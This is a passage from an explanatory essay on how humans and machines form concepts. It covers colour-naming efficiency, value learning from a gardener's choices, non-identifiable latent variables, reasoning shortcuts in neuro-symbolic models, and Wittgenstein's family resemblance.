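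Wilson points out that promiscuous realism and the traditional belief in essences can't both be true but could both be false. Dupré could therefore be wrong even if species have no essences, and Boyd's account is one of the alternatives. In *Promiscuous Realism* (1996), Dupré replied that biologists might still converge on a single conception of species, but that the evidence against this is stronger than Wilson allowed. He argued that as long as biology has no privileged set of kinds, the kinds of everyday language deserve more attention than Wilson gives them.

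Philosophers have recently moved some way towards Dupré's view. Chakravartty writes in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism* (2022) that newer accounts treat a kind's usefulness for the inferences people want to draw as central to it. He thinks it is reasonable to take this seriously, but that anyone who does has to give up traditional realism about kinds. Kinds in economics and sociology are even more problematic than species, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, because people's norms and practices change.

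For someone giving instructions, the metaphysics of categories matters less than how many good ones there are. A machine could have accurate versions of both the botanist's category and the cook's, and still fetch the wrong plant when someone in a kitchen asks for a relative of the onion.

### How people divide up colours

Colour is a good test case because researchers have data from many languages. The spectrum has no physical boundary between green and blue. Speakers of unrelated languages still often divide colours in similar ways, though some languages have many more colour terms than others.

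In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) tested whether these vocabularies are efficient. They used the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and added similar data for English. For each language, they estimated how likely a speaker was to use each word for each chip.

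In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour from the word. The speaker's idea of the colour, *M*, is slightly blurred, because people can't distinguish very similar shades. *W* is the word and *U* is the colour itself. A vocabulary's complexity is I(*M*; *W*), the number of bits its words carry about the speaker's idea. Its accuracy is I(*W*; *U*), the number of bits they carry about the colour. An efficient vocabulary makes

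I(*M*; *W*) − β I(*W*; *U*)

as small as possible, where β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth compared with a bit of complexity.

Suppose, for illustration, that separating light colours from dark ones adds one bit of complexity and 0.9 bits of accuracy, and that splitting each group again adds another bit of complexity but only 0.5 bits of accuracy. When β is 1.2, the first distinction is worth making because its weighted gain in accuracy is 1.08 bits, which exceeds the bit of complexity it adds. The second is not, because its weighted gain is only 0.6 bits. When β is 2.5, both are worth making.

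The model also requires an estimate of how often speakers want to talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues assumed the same pattern for all languages and estimated it from the naming data. This is somewhat circular, so they also tested the model on languages they had left out of the estimate. For these languages, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) reports an average shortfall of 0.18 from the optimum, compared with 0.70 for an earlier measure of efficiency based on the number of common colour words.

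All the languages came close to the theoretical limit, with β only slightly above 1. That would mean little if every sensible vocabulary did equally well, so the researchers compared each language with 39 hypothetical variants. They made these by shifting the language's colour categories around the range of hues, which kept the number of words and the general layout the same. In 93% of cases, the real language had a better trade-off than all its variants.

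The boundaries between colours are far from arbitrary, but no single set of colour concepts is best. Each value of β has its own optimal vocabulary, and a language with few colour words can be about as efficient as one with many. As β rises, the optimal vocabulary gains new categories at particular points, which partly supports Wentworth's expectation of discreteness. However, the categories have soft edges, and some regions of colour have no settled name even in an efficient system.

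The similarity between colours also depends partly on the human eye and brain, not just on the world. The researchers measured it in a space called CIELAB, where the distance between two nearby colours roughly matches how different they look to people. An animal with other receptors would have a different space.

### Need, communication and custom

Human vision shapes the space of colours so strongly that it is hard to tell whether people's needs add anything to colour concepts. Gibson and colleagues argued in 2017 that they do. They had found that people communicate more precisely about warm colours such as red and yellow than about cool ones, and that the objects people talk about tend to have warm colours.

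Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, showed that this argument doesn't work as it stands. For each real language, they generated an artificial vocabulary with the same number of terms by grouping 80 colour chips based only on how similar they look. The artificial vocabularies were also more precise about warm colours, even though communicative need played no part in making them.

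They then tested for need in another way. If a vocabulary carries as much information about colour as it can, there is an exact relationship between how often each colour *c* comes up, P(*c*), and how much uncertainty its names leave on average, S(*c*):

−log P(*c*) = S(*c*) + constant.

The colours people mention most should have the most precise names. For the real languages, this held fairly well when the researchers estimated how often people mention each colour from the colours of foreground objects in photographs (a correlation of 0.83), but poorly when they used the frequencies that would best suit the artificial vocabularies (0.32). They concluded that perception and need both shape colour names. The evidence for need is indirect, since the colours of foreground objects in photographs only roughly indicate which colours people want to mention.

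Experiments with neural networks suggest that efficient colour naming doesn't require a human brain. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game that required them to communicate about colours. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This balance depended heavily on the networks having to use discrete symbols, as people have to use words.

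Custom, in the sense of a vocabulary that speakers inherit and pass on, also seems to matter. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) found that networks which both communicated and learned from earlier generations developed efficient color vocabularies similar to human ones. Neither communication alone nor learning across generations alone produced this as clearly.

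Many colours have no agreed name among the Hadza, a people of northern Tanzania. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the average participant named only 11.7 of 23 coloured tiles, and that the tiles received about eight different names each. Yet when one person gave several tiles the same name, the group fell entirely within one of the colour categories found around the world about 74% of the time. That figure probably overstates the match somewhat, because small groups fit inside a large category more easily than big ones do. Still, people seem able to see many of the same divisions without sharing words for them.

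### Concepts that depend on the mind using them

Colour concepts depend on human eyes but still describe something in the outside world. Other concepts are partly about the mind that uses them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, thinks an AI's concepts will differ most from ours for this second kind.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky replied with a more graded position. He expects a fair amount of agreement on concepts that simply predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement on affordances, meaning what one can do with things. For example, a chair is something to sit on only for a creature with roughly the right body.

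Yudkowsky expects the least agreement on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. His example is *easy to understand*, because a proof can only be easy for a particular mind. An AI that has nothing like human effort might lack the concept and instead sort problems by which of seven methods works on them. But he adds that the concept may be general enough for the AI to have some counterpart.

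He also considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. One participant in the discussion explained that values belong in this group because much of what people want concerns their own experience, such as being happy or free of pain, and because people want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the world has a goal that concerns the robot itself only if the robot is blue.

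The line between reflective concepts and others isn't always clear. One participant listed *apple*, *gluon* and *marriage* as concepts that are not reflective, but another objected to *marriage*. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say two people were never married, while a neighbour would say they were. Whether the couple counts as having been married depends on how much weight the speaker gives to law, religion and tradition.

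Human values depend on what goes on inside humans, but a good reply to Yudkowsky is that human behaviour does too, so an AI that has to predict people needs to model whatever drives them. Treating people as if they were pursuing goals is an efficient way to do that. Knowing even the values that people fail to live up to or explain properly would help the AI, just as knowing the right answers helps someone predict the mistakes in a maths test.

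This reply also applies to *easy to understand*. Once we specify who has to understand, the concept describes something in the AI's environment. What is easy for a twelve-year-old to understand is a fact about twelve-year-olds, and an AI with no sense of effort could learn it from their exam results. The danger is that the AI applies its own standard instead of the reader's when someone asks for an explanation that is easy to understand.

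The reply assumes that using human concepts to predict humans takes relatively little computation. Wentworth offered an extreme counterexample, an AI that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields. It could predict what people would say and do without using any human concepts, and could even pass an exam by simulating the physical behaviour of the examiner. He doesn't expect a real system to work like this, because it would need an absurd amount of computation. The example shows that predicting people requires human concepts only when resources are limited, and his reply to Harwood rests on the same assumption.

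### The things people value and their values

Wentworth distinguishes the things people care about, such as trees, windows and other people, from the values that determine what they want for those things. He has put the probability that the things are natural abstractions at 85% or more. He is less certain that the values are, mainly because they vary so much between distant cultures.

A logger and a conservationist may have exactly the same concept of a forest. They can agree on where a forest is, what lives in it and how quickly it grows, and still disagree about whether to cut it down. An AI that learned the concept perfectly would understand what they disagreed about, but it would not know from the concept alone which of them its user agreed with.

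If Wentworth is right, this still removes a large part of the problem, because someone trying to learn what people value need only consider preferences over ordinary objects. The rest is hard because people are unreliable guides to their own values. Wentworth gave AXRP the example of someone who says their favourite food is kale salad. He suspects that such answers often reflect what sounds good to other people more than what the speaker enjoys.

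### Do evaluative concepts have a shape?

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell argued that there is no reason to expect that anyone could learn a value concept purely from a neutral description of the cases. He was challenging the idea that the meaning of a word like *kind* has two separable parts, a feature of the action and our approval of it. If that idea were right, an outsider who didn't share or understand the approval could still learn the feature and use it to recognise new examples.

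McDowell doubted that any such feature need exist. It can be kind to tell a friend a painful truth or to keep quiet, and to lend money or to refuse. Described without evaluative words, these actions may have nothing in common that would help an outsider identify other kind actions. Philosophers therefore call evaluative concepts "shapeless" at the descriptive level.

Even if this claim is true, kindness depends on the facts. If two situations are identical in every descriptive respect, either the actions in both are kind or neither is. But an enormous list of unrelated cases could also satisfy that condition, and nobody could use half of such a list to predict the rest.

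Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answered this kind of argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). We learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They argued that this would be impossible if the examples had no descriptive pattern in common. Suppose somebody labelled a thousand actions "kind" or "not kind" by tossing a coin. A child who memorised a hundred of the labels would get only about half of the others right. Children who learn the real meaning of "kind" do much better on new cases, so there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

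That seems right, but it leaves open where the pattern is. A child who learns *kind* already dislikes pain, enjoys company and notices when other people are upset. These reactions may be why the examples look alike. The pattern would then still be real and in principle describable, but any description would have to include facts about human beings as well as about the actions.

On that reading, McDowell could be right about the actions alone while Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right about the actions together with the people who judge them. In practice, a machine shown only lists of actions may need a huge number of examples, but it may find a much simpler pattern if it can also observe how people react.

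### How much the gardener adds

The gardener's weeds allow us to put a number on this difference. Suppose that half of all gardeners want dandelions and half don't, and that nothing about a particular dandelion reveals whose garden it is in. Let *W* be whether the plant is a weed and *X* everything that can be measured about the plant. Then

H(*W* | *X*) = 1 bit.

Measuring the plant further will not reduce this uncertainty. If 90% of gardeners disliked dandelions, the uncertainty would fall to 0.47 bits, and a machine could do fairly well by treating every dandelion as a weed, though it would still be wrong in 10% of gardens.

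If the gardener always pulls up the dandelions she doesn't want and leaves the others, a machine that watches her deal with one can remove the whole bit of uncertainty. If she acts against her real preference 10% of the time, perhaps because she is in a hurry, one observation leaves some doubt, but a few more quickly reduce it. The table again takes gardeners to be evenly divided, and it assumes that her mistakes are independent.

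| What the machine observes | Remaining uncertainty about *weed* |
|---|---|
| The plant alone, in any amount of detail | 1 bit |
| The plant and one action, 90% reliable | 0.47 bits |
| The plant and three actions, each 90% reliable | 0.14 bits |
| The plant and one fully reliable action | 0 bits |

Adding the gardener to the observables also changes what the world's structure can determine. Her preference could be close to a natural latent over her behaviour in spring and her behaviour in autumn, though it is not one over the plants. This is because her behaviour in either season reveals her preference fairly well, and the preference may explain most of what her behaviour in the two seasons has in common.

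The assumption that mistakes are independent is important. Suppose the gardener pulls up a certain wildflower every spring because she mistakes the seedlings for another plant. Her actions are consistent, so a machine trained on 20 years of her weeding will become very good at predicting what she pulls up. But the intended concept follows her informed judgment, and those 20 years contain no evidence of it. The machine would need data on what she does after a neighbour identifies the seedlings for her.

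## Why accurate prediction does not settle the representation

Suppose a machine learns to predict everything about the garden, including what the gardener does in it. Even if its predictions are perfect, they may not determine which latent variables it uses.

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two theories can make the same predictions about every possible observation and still differ about what exists. In a deliberately trivial example from 1975, he imagined exchanging the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. Reports of observations contain neither word, so the new book makes the same predictions as the old one, but according to the new book, electrons contain molecules. Quine thought the two books expressed the same theory in different words, because anyone who knew about the exchange could translate between them.

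That kind of difference is a harmless relabelling. But two models can also make the same predictions when no relabelling turns one into the other, and this can happen with just two latent variables.

### Two latents and a rotation

Let *z*₁ be the moisture of a garden bed's soil and *z*₂ its richness. Suppose they vary independently from bed to bed and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The machine receives only plant measurements, *x* = *Gz*, where *z* = (*z*₁, *z*₂) and the matrix *G* contains the effects of *z*₁ and *z*₂ on each measurement.

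A second model uses different latents:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2.

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The first new latent is high for beds that are both wet and rich, and the second is high for beds that are richer than they are wet.

The new latents are also independent standard normals. The probability density of a pair (*z*₁, *z*₂) is proportional to exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points looks the same from every angle. Adjusting the second model's matrix compensates for the rotation. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the measurements in a model of this kind are normally distributed with covariance *GG*ᵀ. A rotation leaves *GG*ᵀ unchanged, so both models give every possible set of measurements the same probability, and more measurements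 of the same kind can never favour one model over the other.

The models disagree about which beds are wet. The conditions *z*₁ > 0 and *u*₁ > 0 each select half of the plane, but their boundaries are 45 degrees apart. The halves therefore differ in two 45-degree wedges, which make up a quarter of the plane, and a sprinkler that used *u*₁ to measure moisture would treat 25% of the beds wrongly. A turn of 90 degrees would do no harm, because it only swaps the latents and reverses the sign of one. A turn of 45 degrees is the worst case, because it leaves each new latent halfway between the two old ones.

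Squires and Ravikumar also describe two models that differ in how they explain randomness. In garden terms, suppose a machine checks each of many plots once and sees a yellow flower in half of them. In the first model, three-quarters of the plots contain dandelions, and each of those plots has a two-thirds chance of showing a flower. In the second, half the plots contain dandelions, and those plots always show a flower. If the machine sees no flower in a plot, the chance that the plot contains dandelions is 50% under the first model and zero under the second.

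More single visits could not separate the two models, but having the machine visit each plot twice could. If flowering on one visit is independent of flowering on the other, the first model predicts flowers on both visits in ¾ × (⅔)² = ⅓ of the plots, while the second predicts them in half.

### When independence is not enough

The rotation preserves independence because a cloud of normal variables is round. If moisture and richness were spread evenly over a square, a 45-degree turn would produce a diamond, whose coordinates are not independent because one must be near zero when the other is at its extreme. For linear mixtures like *Gz*, requiring independence is enough to recover the latents up to their order, sign and scale, if no more than one of them is normal. Engineers use this method, called independent component analysis, to separate voices that several microphones recorded together.

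Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence is not enough to recover the latents when the mixing can be curved. They assumed only that the latents are independent and that a smooth, reversible function turns them into the measurements. For two measurements, their construction defines *y*₁ as the percentile of the first and *y*₂ as the percentile of the second among cases with the same first measurement. Whatever *y*₁ is, *y*₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the two are independent.

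This produces independent "causes" for almost any pair of measurements. But *y*₁ is just the first measurement on another scale, and that measurement may be an arbitrary mixture of the real causes. Starting from the second measurement would give a different but equally good answer.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues extended the point in 2019 to methods meant to find separate factors, such as shape and colour, in unlabelled images. They showed that any two or more independent latents with a continuous distribution can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new latent depends on every old one, without changing the joint distribution. In the proof, they stretch each latent until it follows a bell curve, apply the rotation again, and then reverse the stretching. The result assumes that the learner has no labels and that its model is flexible enough to undo the mixing.

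These theorems rule out a guarantee of recovering the intended latents, but they don't show that every learner will fail. Some functions are much easier for networks to learn than others, and these latents may be among the easy ones. If so, success would come from the network and its training, and good predictions alone would not confirm that the network had learned them.

### When the answers are also fixed

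Labels remove only some of the ambiguity. Suppose two weeding machines give the same answer for every plant they could encounter. In each machine, a function *h* turns a photograph into an internal representation, and a function *c*, called the head, turns that representation into an answer. The whole predictor is *f* = *c* ∘ *h*, meaning *h* followed by *c*.

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, groups the pairs (*h*, *c*) that produce the same predictor and calls each group a fibre. A predictor determines a property of the representation exactly when that property has the same value for every pair in the predictor's fibre.

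Many interesting properties fail this test, because one can always append a number that the head ignores:

*h*′(*x*) = (*h*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) and *c*′(*u*, *v*) = *c*(*u*).

Here *q*(*x*) could be the time of day in the photograph. The machine's answers don't change, but its representation now varies with the light and is less compact than it could be. Someone who trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from inside a network, would find the time of day in the representation and might wrongly conclude that the machine uses it to recognise weeds.

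The criterion is little more than a careful definition, but it is useful because it makes counterexamples like this one easy to produce. It also shows that if two plants get different answers, every representation in the fibre must distinguish between them. The answers therefore set a minimum on the distinctions the machine represents, though it may represent any number of others.

The pairs we allow determine how much else accurate prediction leaves open. A network that can hold only one internal number may be unable to store the time of day. Sevetlidis also compared models trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, and found that different training constraints led to different representations at similar accuracy.

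For a family of models that includes ordinary language models, exact agreement on the output probabilities can determine the representation up to a linear transformation, given some conditions. But two real models rarely agree exactly. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models in this family can have very dissimilar representations even when their output probabilities are nearly the same, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also observed this in networks trained to classify small photographs.

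Suppose two classifiers are given a picture of a dog, and both assign almost all the probability to "dog". The first gives "cat" a probability of one in a million and "lorry" one in a billion, and the second reverses these figures. The divergence between their answers is about a hundred-thousandth of a bit, too small for any ordinary test to detect. Yet the first classifier treats dogs as much more like cats than like lorries, and the second does the opposite.

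Nielsen and colleagues also constructed another measure of distance between output distributions, and models that are close by that measure do have similar representations. Models that are close by the usual measure can have different representations partly because it gives very little weight to unlikely answers.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

One might try to avoid this by building the intended concepts into the system by name. A neuro-symbolic predictor does so with a neural network that extracts concepts from an image and fixed logical rules that turn those concepts into an answer. Because people write the rules, they tend to assume that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

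A system can give correct answers that obey the rules while its concepts mean something other than intended. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a reasoning shortcut. One of its examples is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the car's network sets "red light" to true for pedestrians as well. The car still stops whenever it should, and even training data with every combination of lights and pedestrians would not expose the mistake, because the rule treats the two alike. If an engineer then puts the network into an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians.

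In a smaller case, we can list every shortcut. A network must assign a value from 0 to 9 to each handwritten digit, and a fixed rule adds the values up. Its only training examples are images of a 2 and a 3 with the answer 5, and images of a 2 and a 4 with the answer 6. Six different assignments of values to the 2, 3 and 4 fit both examples.

| Value given to the shape 2 | Value given to the shape 3 | Value given to the shape 4 | Answer to 3 + 4 |
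|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| **2** | **3** | **4** | **7** |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row is right. The other rows also fit because raising the value of the 2 by one and lowering the other two values by one leaves both sums unchanged. A thousand more images of the same two sums would not rule them out. If the network also has to get 2 + 2 = 4, the shape 2 must have the value 2, which determines the other values.

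The case also assumes that the network processes each image separately. A network that processes both images together could assign the first pair any two values that add up to 5 and the second pair any two that add up to 6. There are six ways to do the first and seven to do the second, so 42 assignments fit instead of six.

In general, let *g* be the true concepts behind an example, α(*g*) the concepts the network assigns, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The perfect assignments are those with

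β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data,

and all of them except the intended one are shortcuts. Their number can grow extremely fast. If *M* combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, the network can rearrange them in *M*^*M* ways. Take three switches and a rule that gives only whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even. Four combinations lead to each answer, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 perfect assignments, even when the training data contain every combination.

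*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as two digits that can trade places without changing any required sum. If exchanging two concept values turns one perfect assignment into another, there is certainly a shortcut. But Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts can exist even when no such exchange does. In the table, for example, no exchange of two values turns one row into another, yet five of the six rows are wrong.

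### How often shortcuts occur

Even when shortcuts exist, training may not find them. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, measured how often it does. They tested three kinds of system: DeepProbLog, which adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that would give an answer; Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for breaking the rules; and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. For each system and task, they trained new models until 30 fitted the answers almost perfectly, then checked the concepts those models had learned.

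On the odd-or-even task with three switches, all the models learned a shortcut. On the addition of two handwritten digits, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the Semantic Loss models and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks did. The training data for both tasks contained every possible combination, so missing data cannot explain the shortcuts.

These rates are less surprising given how many wrong assignments fit. A network that chose at random among the 65,536 perfect assignments for the switches would almost never find the right one. It is more surprising that 17% of Semantic Loss models learned the digits correctly, since addition also allows an enormous number of shortcuts. Training seems to have made the intended concepts more likely than random choice would, but not nearly likely enough to rely on.

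When the researchers changed the architecture so that each model processed every concept separately, the rate of shortcuts fell to zero for all three systems on both tasks. This makes sense for addition with complete data, because the training set includes 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on, and each of these sums has a different answer that identifies the digit.

Wang and colleagues turned this observation into a guarantee in 2023. Suppose that the same reader handles each of *k* inputs and that *k* copies of one value never give the same answer as *k* copies of another. Then, as the error in the answers approaches zero, the error in the concepts is at most of the order of

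(error in the answers)^(1/*k*).

For two digits, the error in the concepts can be about the square root of the error in the answers. If a reader misreads a certain digit 10% of the time, it misreads both images in a pair of that digit only about 1% of the time, so a small error in the answers can accompany a fairly large error in the concepts. This is no longer possible when the answers have no errors at all.

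Processing the digits separately was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. They also trained models on a few sums and products of the same images. Every model in the table processed the digits separately. The table gives the F1 score for the concepts, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100.

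| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of 16 pairs | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The same, with some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| The same, with concept labels and a reward for using all digits | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| A few sums only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same images, with sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The answer scores barely reflected errors in the digits. In the first row, Semantic Loss scored 99.3 on the sums and Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1, even though both got essentially every digit wrong.

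Concept labels alone helped much less than one might hope. In the digit reader with two sums, labelling a single image "3" would determine all three values, because the sums relate them. In this experiment, the even and odd digits never appeared in the same sum, so a label for one group gave no information about the other. Labelling every concept in every combination would always work, but is often impractical.

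Adding a second task worked best, though the choice of task matters. If the small digit reader must also output the products 6 and 8, only the correct row of its table remains. If it must instead identify the larger digit in each pair, the first three rows remain, and two of them are wrong. Marconato and colleagues describe a similar failure when a comparison is added to an addition task. Requiring the network to redraw each image from the value it assigns would remove only the row that gives a 2 and a 4 the same value.

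The 2023 experiments also included real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions but 39.4 on the concepts. With concept labels, its concept score rose to 60.5 and its action score fell to 68.2. A network trained directly on the concepts scored about the same on them, 60.3, so the remaining concept errors seem to come from the ordinary difficulty of recognising things in traffic.

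It is hard to know how common shortcuts are outside such benchmarks, because checking for them requires concept labels, which most real datasets lack. One check that doesn't need labels is to train several models and compare their concepts. If the models fit the answers equally well but assign different concepts to the same inputs, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts are weaker evidence that the models have avoided shortcuts, since they may all have learned the same one.

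### Assumptions that single out a representation

In all the negative results, the learner lacks the information or assumptions it needs to identify the latents. Researchers have found many additions that make this possible, including the conditions for a natural latent, changes in the surroundings, deliberate interventions, a preference for few connections, and known classes. The rotated garden shows how each one works.

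Suppose the machine also sees beds from a second environment, a region where rainfall is erratic. The variance of moisture there is 4 instead of 1, but richness varies as before and the soil affects the plants in the same way. The cloud of points from this region is therefore stretched along the moisture axis. In the rotated model, the covariance between *u*₁ and *u*₂ in this region is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent. A learner that requires independent latents in both regions has to reject the rotation.

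The second region helps only because its two variances are unequal. If both had risen to 4, the cloud would have been larger but still round. The argument also fails if the soil affects plants differently in the two regions, because the learner could then explain any change by adjusting the matrix.

An intervention works more directly. Watering a bed raises *z*₁ and leaves *z*₂ alone, but in the rotated model it raises *u*₁ and lowers *u*₂ by the same amount. If a machine is told that watering changes only one latent, it can reject the rotated model. But that assumption can be wrong. If the gardener waters with dissolved fertiliser, moisture and richness rise together, and a machine that assumes a single change will confidently adopt a latent that mixes the two.

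Sparsity means that each latent affects only a few of the measurements. Suppose moisture affects leaf size and drooping, while richness affects colour and height. The correct model then needs four connections between latents and measurements, but the 45-degree rotation needs eight because each of its latents affects all four measurements. A learner that prefers fewer connections will choose the correct model. This preference is likely to be right when each cause affects only a few measurements, but if moisture and richness both affected every measurement, it would give the learner no reason to choose the correct model.

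Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, identify concepts by comparing classes. In one of their examples, sharks are predators with sleek bodies that live in the ocean, and turtles have shells and also live in the ocean. They prove that a learner can separate the concepts found only in sharks from those that apply to turtles if it knows which animal each image shows. This comparison doesn't separate *predator* from *sleek body*, because both apply only to sharks. For that, the learner needs another class with just one of the two, such as crocodiles, which are predators without sleek bodies. If the classes are varied enough, the learner can recover every concept that depends on the class, up to relabelling and a change of scale.

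The result is more general than most because it does not require a particular type of concept or a particular formula for the mixing. But it still assumes that the mixing is smooth and reversible, that the learned model has no more connections between classes and concepts than the true one, and that the concepts are independent within each class. Zheng and colleagues defend the last assumption with the example of wings and feathers, which go together across animals but which they treat as independent among birds. That seems doubtful if the birds include chicks and adults, since age affects both wings and feathers.

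Something also has to determine the classes. If a botanist and a cook each sorted the same plants, the learner could correctly identify different concepts from the two sortings.

Each of these results requires an extra assumption in addition to good predictions. The learner gets a unique answer if that assumption is true, but may get a unique wrong answer if it is false, and the predictions may look just as good.

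### Measuring whether the right concepts were found

Researchers usually check identifiability on artificial data, where they know the true latents and can compare them with the learned ones. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that common measures for this comparison can give badly misleading scores. They built representations by hand instead of training them, so that any wrong score had to come from the measure.

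One popular measure, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each true latent with a learned one and averages the correlations. It works poorly when the true latents are correlated with each other. If moisture and shade have a correlation of 0.95, a variable that tracks only shade scores 0.95 for moisture. In the tests, representations that mixed the latents scored as high as 0.97.

This measure can also give pure noise a high score. With *m* random variables and *n* samples, the best match for a true latent has a correlation of roughly √(2 ln *m* / *n*). For 10,000 variables and 100 samples, that is about 0.43. This error is a particular risk for researchers who look for concepts inside large networks, because they often have far more variables than true concepts to compare them with.

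A second measure, called DCI disentanglement, checks whether each learned variable helps to predict only one true latent. It gave a perfect score to a representation that had lost nine of ten latents, because the remaining variable still predicted only one latent. A third, *R*², measures how well a linear formula can recover the true latents from the learned ones. It was the most robust of the three, but it cannot detect a rotation. The garden's rotated latents would get a perfect *R*² because a linear formula can reverse the rotation, but their mean correlation would be only 0.71.

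No single score is therefore enough, and the right measure depends on how someone wants to use the representation. A rotation may not matter if the gardener plans to train another model on the latents, but if she plans to connect the first latent to a sprinkler, she can't rely on a perfect *R*².

Even the list of true latents can be a matter of choice. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. An engineer can measure all four, but the temperature fixes the resistance, and the resistance and current together fix the voltage, so only two can vary freely. A system that represents just temperature and current keeps all the information, and one that represents all four also describes the circuit correctly. Which description is better depends on what the engineer wants to use it for.

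## Why definitions and examples leave a concept's boundary open

The gardener can't set the machine's latent variables directly. She can define *weed* for it or show it examples, but either way her instructions won't settle whether some plants are weeds.

### What games have in common

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all the things we call games have in common, and told his readers to look before answering. Chess has a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall isn't competing with anyone. Tennis takes skill, while roulette is all luck. No single feature seems to be shared by all games, but each game resembles some of the others, much as relatives may share a nose or a way of walking. Wittgenstein called this family resemblance.

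A better definition might still exist. The philosopher Bernard Suits proposed in 1978 that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". This fits golf, since the easiest way to get a ball into a hole is to carry it there, but it is hard to say what the obstacle is in ring-a-ring o' roses. Even if Suits was right, people had used the word "game" for centuries without his definition, so something else must have guided their use of it.

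Knowledge has also been hard to define. Philosophers long defined it as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most of us would say she doesn't know the time. Philosophers have since written dozens of papers without agreeing on a definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

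Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, based an experiment on Wittgenstein's remark. They chose six everyday categories and 20 members of each, ranging from obvious members to doubtful ones, such as cars and elevators for vehicles. Each of 400 students listed the attributes of six items, with 90 seconds for each item. An attribute received one point for every member of the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' points.

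In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two, none did. Even these shared attributes were mostly useless as definitions. All fruits are edible, for example, but so is bread. The family resemblance scores, by contrast, closely matched other people's ratings of how good an example each item was, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94.

| Category | Attributes shared by the five most typical members | Attributes shared by the five least typical |
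|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicles | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 16 | 0 |
| Weapons | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 21 | 0 |

People who heard about the experiment generally insisted that a category's members must have many attributes in common, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that this is because people think of the best examples, which do share many. Someone who defines *vehicle* while picturing cars and buses will probably write a definition that fits cars and buses but not every vehicle.

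People listing attributes could have left out those too obvious to write down. Members of narrower categories also share more attributes. When Rosch and Mervis repeated the task with pictures of individual chairs, cars and lamps, they found many more attributes common to all members of a category, though typical members still had more in common with the rest than atypical members did.

### A vehicle in the park

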